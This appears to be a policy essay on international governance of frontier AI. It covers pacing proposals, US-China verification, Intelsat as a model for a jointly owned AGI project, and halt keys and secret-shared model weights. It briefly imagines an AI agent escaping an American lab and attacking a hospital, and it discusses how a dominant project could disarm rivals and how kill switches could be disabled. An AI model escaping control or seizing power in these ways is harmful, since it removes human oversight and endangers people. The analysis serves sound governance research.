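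In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Second, democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

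Amodei's proposals of November 2026, summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), would put the second step into American law. Government or licensed testers could block a model's release and even its internal training. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond capability thresholds set by law without matching gains in safety and security. The "speed limit" would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

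Anthropic has on its own adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. It has also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls the waiting period a first small step and says it may get longer.

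Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, as an optimistic case, that AI needs six more generations of models once it can improve itself. The waiting periods would then add at most:

6 × 14 = 84 days

At 60 to 90 days per generation, they would add 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. On this assumption, even the proposed law would provide at best about a year, the lower end of the one to two years Amodei wants, and Anthropic's own rule would provide less than three months.

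The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested deciding in advance what would trigger a pause in AI development. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to decide when AI had begun to speed up its own development dramatically. The United States would promise to stop frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties on AI and on other problems that very fast progress would create, such as new weapons.

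A date fixed by a trigger could help, since governments easily put off action when a problem grows gradually, and a date gives officials something to prepare for. But one month is very little time to negotiate, and the United States would probably keep the final say. If it ended the month far ahead of everyone else, it might have little reason to honour what it had signed. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes the proposal and says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice. Forethought does not plan to continue most of this work.

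### What governments have agreed so far

No government has endorsed anything as ambitious as these plans. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could help the two governments quickly establish that an incident was an accident, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital.

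Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Inspectors could not check such a promise because they would not know which decisions it covers or what counts as involvement.

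*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, reviews past cooperation and examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars. The paper discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These methods vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues stress that both countries would have to trust the research behind them. IFP recommends that the United States use the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures.

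Financial auditing is an encouraging precedent. For years China cited state secrecy in refusing to let American inspectors examine the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors reviewed audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the US audit regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time. China granted this access without joining an international body or giving up control of any company. But it did so to protect access to American investors, which is worth less to a government than a possible military advantage from AI.

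On 23 November 2026, Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can convene governments and embarrass them but cannot make them negotiate. The United States, which had rejected global governance of AI at the summit in India nine months earlier, would be the hardest to persuade.

### Punishing a great power

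Under all of these agreements, the United States and China could each refuse to accept a penalty, because no higher authority could compel them. The same problem defeated the Baruch Plan in 1946. The FATF's mild response to American backsliding on company ownership suggests that even a well-established body is cautious about confronting a powerful member.

Automatic trade restrictions would help a little, because no great power could veto them. China and the United States can also hurt each other without a court. China depends on foreign chips, and the United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Chinese minerals. The dispute over auditing shows that such pressure can change Chinese policy on a moderately important matter. It probably could not make either government abandon a project it considered vital to its survival. An agreement between them would therefore last only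 as long as both thought they were better off in it, and penalties would mainly deter small violations by making them unprofitable.

Sabotage is a rival means of enforcement with some appeal, because it requires neither UN votes nor the consent of the country being stopped. A government that feared a foreign AI project could hack the developer's computers and corrupt a training run, cut off the data centre's electricity, or bomb the building. If the threat was believable, the other country might hold back without a treaty.

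Attacks on Iran's nuclear program have had discouraging results. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have built, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium. After the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Sabotage can delay a project, but it also gives the target a reason to hide the next one from inspectors as well as attackers.

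An attacker would also decide alone which projects were too dangerous, and the victim might mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. The draft by Scher and colleagues is better in this respect because countries would agree on the limits in advance and start with diplomacy and sanctions. Its last resort carries the same danger of war if the violator has nuclear weapons.

### Speed, incumbents and rivals

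Diplomacy usually moves much more slowly than AI development. Belfield expects that building the necessary institutions may take years or decades. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit and settle the detailed standards later. They also suggested that a small group of countries could begin before the rest. More than three years later, governments have a network of testing institutes but no organisation that certifies countries.

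Governments can act fast when they have prepared. The final talks on the 1963 test ban took ten days, after diplomats and scientists had spent years working out what each side could detect and what it would accept. This is the best argument for drafting AI agreements now, even unpopular ones. If a serious accident changes opinion in Washington and Beijing, officials will need a text and working instruments, and won't have time to develop them from scratch.

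Another worry is that the rules will protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

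Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to pay for audits. A waiting period might even help competitors, since they could use their own weaker models while the leader waited. By contrast, a ban on new training with Scher and colleagues' thresholds would stop anyone from legally training a general model to compete with the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell. Governments would probably have to control prices or require the companies to license their models, which the draft's main provisions do not address. Karpf's complaint is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the law, but it doesn't show that the law would be bad.

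The argument that restraint helps rivals depends on how far ahead the restrained country is. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. The 14-day wait would use up much less of the lead but provide much less time for safety work.

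Amodei argues that the United States can slow China by tightening chip controls, and that it has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. This may work for a year or so, but it gives China no share in the arrangement, and tighter controls could make coordination with China, the third step of Amodei's plan, harder to reach. A longer slowdown would need Chinese participation, and China would want something in return, most obviously chips.

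### Whether the agreements would be enough

Some critics think that most of these plans would fail even if governments adopted them. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate. Häggström compares the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop instead of slowing down. Scher and colleagues argue that an international body can require companies to use the best known safety methods, but that this doesn't help if those methods don't work on superintelligence.

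If advocates of a halt are right about the danger, certification and chip agreements would mainly ensure that every country followed the same procedures while making the same mistake. But a milder agreement could build what a halt would need. Belfield's chip register, Trager and colleagues' trained regulators and the testing institutes would all make it easier to stop later. Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning in their own staged plan, although they warn that with delay, more chips will spread to more places and hidden state projects may begin.

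The size of the risk is disputed, and a halt of several decades would mean giving up a great deal, including medicines that AI might have helped to discover. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably prefer standards and a speed limit, while one that puts it at 50% should want the halt. Governments that disagree this much could still agree to count chips and test each other's verification equipment, because both would need the results.

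## A jointly owned AI project, and which of its safeguards need joint ownership

None of these agreements would give other countries a vote inside the project that builds the most powerful AI. Supporters of joint ownership think some of the project's decisions are too important to leave to one government or company, however good the rules are. Their best precedent is Intelsat, a satellite network that states jointly owned from 1964. William MacAskill, who also proposed the one-month pause and convention, has modelled a detailed plan for AI on Intelsat.

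### Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. A 1962 law set up COMSAT, a private company that raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country signed up. But the government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served mainly rich countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

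Members put in capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Each member's votes depended on its expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic, so the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. That share would shrink as more countries joined, but could never fall below 50.5%.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States had to persuade at least one European country. If 60 days passed without agreement on a budget, contract or launch, the United States needed only another 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

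COMSAT, a private American company, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites, while the other members were part owners without operational control. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The founders moved quickly partly because they agreed on temporary terms in 1964 and postponed their disagreements. The United States expected to lose power when the members renegotiated those terms. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT by 1979.

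The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), not Intelsat, oversaw who could use the radio frequencies that Intelsat's satellites depended on. Two satellites that use the same frequency from neighbouring positions in orbit can interfere with each other, and the ITU, a UN agency that owns no satellites, exists partly to prevent this. Its member governments, with one vote each, agree which frequency bands satellites may use. A government that plans a satellite files the details with the ITU, negotiates with any government whose earlier filing conflicts with it, and then gets an entry in an international register. The ITU can't fine anyone who ignores the register, but operators have a strong reason to respect it because interference spoils their own signals too. The United States had insisted on weighted votes in Intelsat, which it was paying for, but accepted equal votes in the ITU.

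Intelsat was almost the only provider of international satellite links until the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest, and four years later the American company PanAmSat began launching rival satellites. Competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, and that many of the state telephone companies that owned it also decided whether competitors could enter their national markets (Hecker 2005, *Telecommunications*, testimony for the GAO, the US Congress's audit office). Intelsat's owners were unhappy too. According to an earlier GAO report, also titled *Telecommunications*, many of them thought that its duty to serve every country without price discrimination and its intergovernmental structure made it hard to compete.

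Congress used access to the American market to speed up the privatisation of Intelsat. A 2000 law tied the organisation's American licences to privatisation, and a U.S. Senate report on the bill had described market access as leverage. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company. It had already announced its decision to privatise in 1999, so American pressure was not the only cause. Still, the United States had plenty of influence over Intelsat long after losing its guaranteed majority.

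The governments kept a small supervisory body, ITSO, which owns no satellites. It has 149 member states and makes sure that the company maintains global coverage, gives all countries fair access and serves customers who depend on it for basic connections, according to ITSO (2026). These duties now fall on SES, which bought Intelsat in July 2025. ITSO relies on a contract with the company and on the frequencies that member states let the company use. If the company misuses those frequencies, gives them up or goes bankrupt, governments may reassign them only to operators that sign a similar contract, according to ITSO (2025).

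Monitoring and a means of enforcement have therefore outlasted joint ownership by 25 years. Their weak point is funding, since ITSO's members pay no dues and, according to Warren Communications News (2025), ITSO has complained that Intelsat had not funded it sufficiently in recent years.

### MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later.

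The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that follow the rules on training and don't attack members, would get 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and companies, but companies would get no votes. The project would own the models and hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build them.

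Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside it. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that an approved model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

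A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whose values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters more than it may seem. If companies bought all of the 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the American share would be:

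52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could meet the first condition without any other country. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree would constrain it, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that requirement. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and this omission would be easy to correct.

The best argument for the plan is about political power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the fact that the first project to build AGI would decide what the AI obeys. If AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm its rivals. Its board would in effect be a world government. Company boards aren't designed for that role, and a single national government might turn into a dictatorship. If several democratic governments owned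 the project together, each would have reason to fear the others and insist on checks.

The Americans who proposed international ownership in 1946 thought inspectors would miss too much. MacAskill's argument would hold even if inspectors missed nothing, because fines and trade sanctions stop working once a project is more powerful than the countries that impose them. A monopoly would also let the project slow down at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it, and MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

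MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively. The arrangement would be very unusual, bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. The project would also speed up AI by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, though MacAskill would accept faster progress in return for more control over it. According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, and now thinks AI's self-improvement is more likely to be fairly muted and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe. If so, the first project is less likely to become a world government, and the main reason for joint ownership is much weaker.

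### A closed consortium and an open company

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a stricter kind of joint project. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute limit, for which they suggest 10^24 operations. It would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing ones, and would make them more capable only if that succeeded. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, but only selected researchers would see the most sensitive work. Many members would therefore own part of a laboratory that their own experts could not enter. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to this.

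In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) favours a company, or several, that people and governments all over the world can invest in. The company would follow the laws of its host state, which would promise not to nationalise it. Some shares could carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, and the host could reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. Bostrom thinks rivals would be less desperate to race or sabotage a project if they owned part of it.

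Joint ownership through shares would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation and would need little public money. But most people own few shares or none, and the host state could still tax the profits heavily or restrict sales abroad. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He also treats safety rules as separate from ownership. Governments would write the rules and could enforce them whoever held the shares.

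### What could work without joint ownership

Most of MacAskill's provisions pass the separability test, meaning that an outsider can carry them out with only information, access and a right to penalise. They could therefore apply to a project owned by one state or by private investors.

| Provision | What could replace joint ownership | What other countries lose |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved training above 10^27 operations | A treaty and national laws | Little, if the host state enforces the limit |
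| Model access for countries that comply | A supply contract or trade agreement | A vote on prices and terms |
| No AI trade with countries that don't comply | Trade laws and chip licences | Little |
| A share of the profits | A tax or royalty that a treaty requires the host to pass on | An owner's legal claim if the host stops paying |
| No AI that is loyal to one country or person | A standard, with tests and audits | A vote on cases the standard does not cover |
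| Strong security for model weights | Licence conditions and inspections | Little |
| Halt keys and divided weights | A treaty, or a contract with chip suppliers | Little, if the keys work |
| Choice of developer, research aims and size of training runs | Only outer limits | The decision itself |

Votes are most useful for decisions that nobody foresaw. Bostrom compares a fast-moving AI project to a military campaign, which commanders can't run from a book of regulations. A board can vote on a new problem the same day, while a treaty amendment may take years. But under MacAskill's plan, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone, so the other founders would gain real influence only over the listed major decisions. A treaty that required six countries to approve each release could give them the same veto, and therefore some operational control, without ownership.

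An owner can choose directly what a project builds, while a regulator with a veto can only forbid the worse option, although governments can also pay a private developer to pursue the better one. For example, the American government wanted Intelsat to use satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because they work with simpler ground stations that poor countries could afford. AT&T had been working on a lower-orbit system that needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations. The power to make this kind of choice is probably the greatest practical advantage of owning a project, but in Intelsat's case it went mostly to the United States, which had 60% of the votes.

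Equity also gives countries a reason to stop competing. China might be more willing to limit its own developers if it shared in the gains of an American project. Bostrom expects only a modest effect, since a rival would still worry about depending on foreign technology. In his model, China could buy the shares without a joint government project. Owning them would not automatically give China the technical information that Intelsat's members received, but most members of MAGIC would not automatically get it either.

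### Halt keys and divided weights

MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the project's data centres. They are meant to deter the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI. Bostrom explains how something similar could protect the foreign investors in a private company. Each of *M* countries gets a secret cryptographic key, which it uses to send signed messages to the data centre at regular intervals. The chips keep working only while at least *N* messages arrive. If *h* countries must act together to stop the chips, the right setting is:

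N = M − h + 1

If there are nine countries and a halt requires six of them, then *N*, the number of messages the chips need to keep running, is four. If six countries withhold their messages, only three arrive and the chips stop, but no country can stop them alone.

Holders of halt keys would still need separate monitoring, by inspectors or instruments, to know what the chips are doing and when to halt them. A treaty could reserve the keys for enforcement after a specified breach, but the data centre can only count the messages, not detect why some are missing. Six countries could therefore stop the project over an unrelated dispute, such as one about steel tariffs. In practice, the keys would give their holders a share of control regardless of the treaty's terms. Requiring more countries for a halt would make abuse less likely, but would also make it harder to stop a real violation in time.

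A host state might still accept foreign keys in return for something it needs. The United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its AI chips, and foreign governments could make the keys a condition of supply. The keys would also make it easier to believe an American promise not to seize the project, and that could attract investors and foreign researchers. They might discourage sabotage too, by giving worried countries a less violent way to stop the project. But MacAskill would give keys only to the founders, so the keys would do little to reassure China.

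The United States would probably refuse to let foreign governments switch off these data centres, because American companies and perhaps the armed forces would depend on them. MacAskill concedes that the country plausibly "wouldn't stand for this" and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If half the computing power were in the United States and the other founders destroyed the rest, a training run that had used all the computing power would take about twice as long, which would seriously delay the project but not stop it.

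The host could also accept the keys and later try to disable them. Its soldiers could occupy the building while engineers replaced the parts that check for messages. The switch would have to work before the engineers finished, and Ansari notes that enforcement mechanisms built into chips are not yet reliable enough for governance. Other countries would notice an occupation, and Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad so that the countries housing them could seize them in response. Secret tampering would be more dangerous, because the other countries might not discover it until they tried to use their keys.

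To prevent a different kind of seizure, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders part of the decryption key, so that six would have to cooperate to open the file. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides the key in a curve (here, a polynomial of degree five) and gives each country one point on it. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

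This protects a stored file well, but the chips need usable weights whenever the model runs or trains. Without further protection, a host that controls the building might copy them from the chips' memory. Divided weights would therefore be most useful for a finished model that the founders had not yet agreed to release. Once the model was answering millions of questions a day in American data centres, the other founders' parts of the key would protect the weights much less.

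Neither the halt keys nor the division of the weights depends on who owns the project. Bostrom designed the halt keys for a private company, and a treaty could require the same company to divide its weights. MacAskill's argument about political power therefore supports shared technical control more than shared ownership. If the United States became powerful enough to ignore sanctions, it could also ignore a board vote. A working halt key might still stop it if the other countries used the key early enough.

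### Checking a joint project

A joint project would still have to check everyone else, so it would need most of the monitoring and enforcement that an agreement without joint ownership needs, in addition to a laboratory. Intelsat never had a complete monopoly, because the Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and other countries later built regional systems. An AI project with competitors could not safely slow down, and being able to do so is one of its main purposes. MAGIC's members would therefore have to verify each other's compliance with the ban on outside training, keep a directory of chips and restrict exports to countries that broke the rules. MacAskill's plan requires similar checks before a country counts as in good standing.

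In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare proposals for an international AI monopoly to the atomic plans of 1946 and expect some of the same obstacles. They also warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would defeat a monopoly however many countries owned it. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail.

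The project would also need supervision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects the project's member states to keep restricting it as needed, and warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government and recommends many of the controls that others want for companies. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and report concerns anonymously.

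Joint ownership could make some of these controls harder to keep independent. Intelsat's competitors complained that many of its owners also regulated competitors' access to national markets. The owners of an AI project would similarly profit from releasing a model that their own regulators were supposed to judge. Even countries outside MacAskill's project would receive part of the profits if they stayed in good standing. That would give them a reason to keep the rules, but also to overlook a safety problem that might delay a valuable model.

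An outside inspectorate would therefore need its own staff, a right of entry and money that did not come from the project, unlike ITSO. It would also need countries willing to act on its findings. If the United States had 52% of the votes and half of the data centres, the other founders could not outvote it on ordinary matters or send police into its buildings. They could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or use their halt keys, and they could do the same to a privately owned American company.
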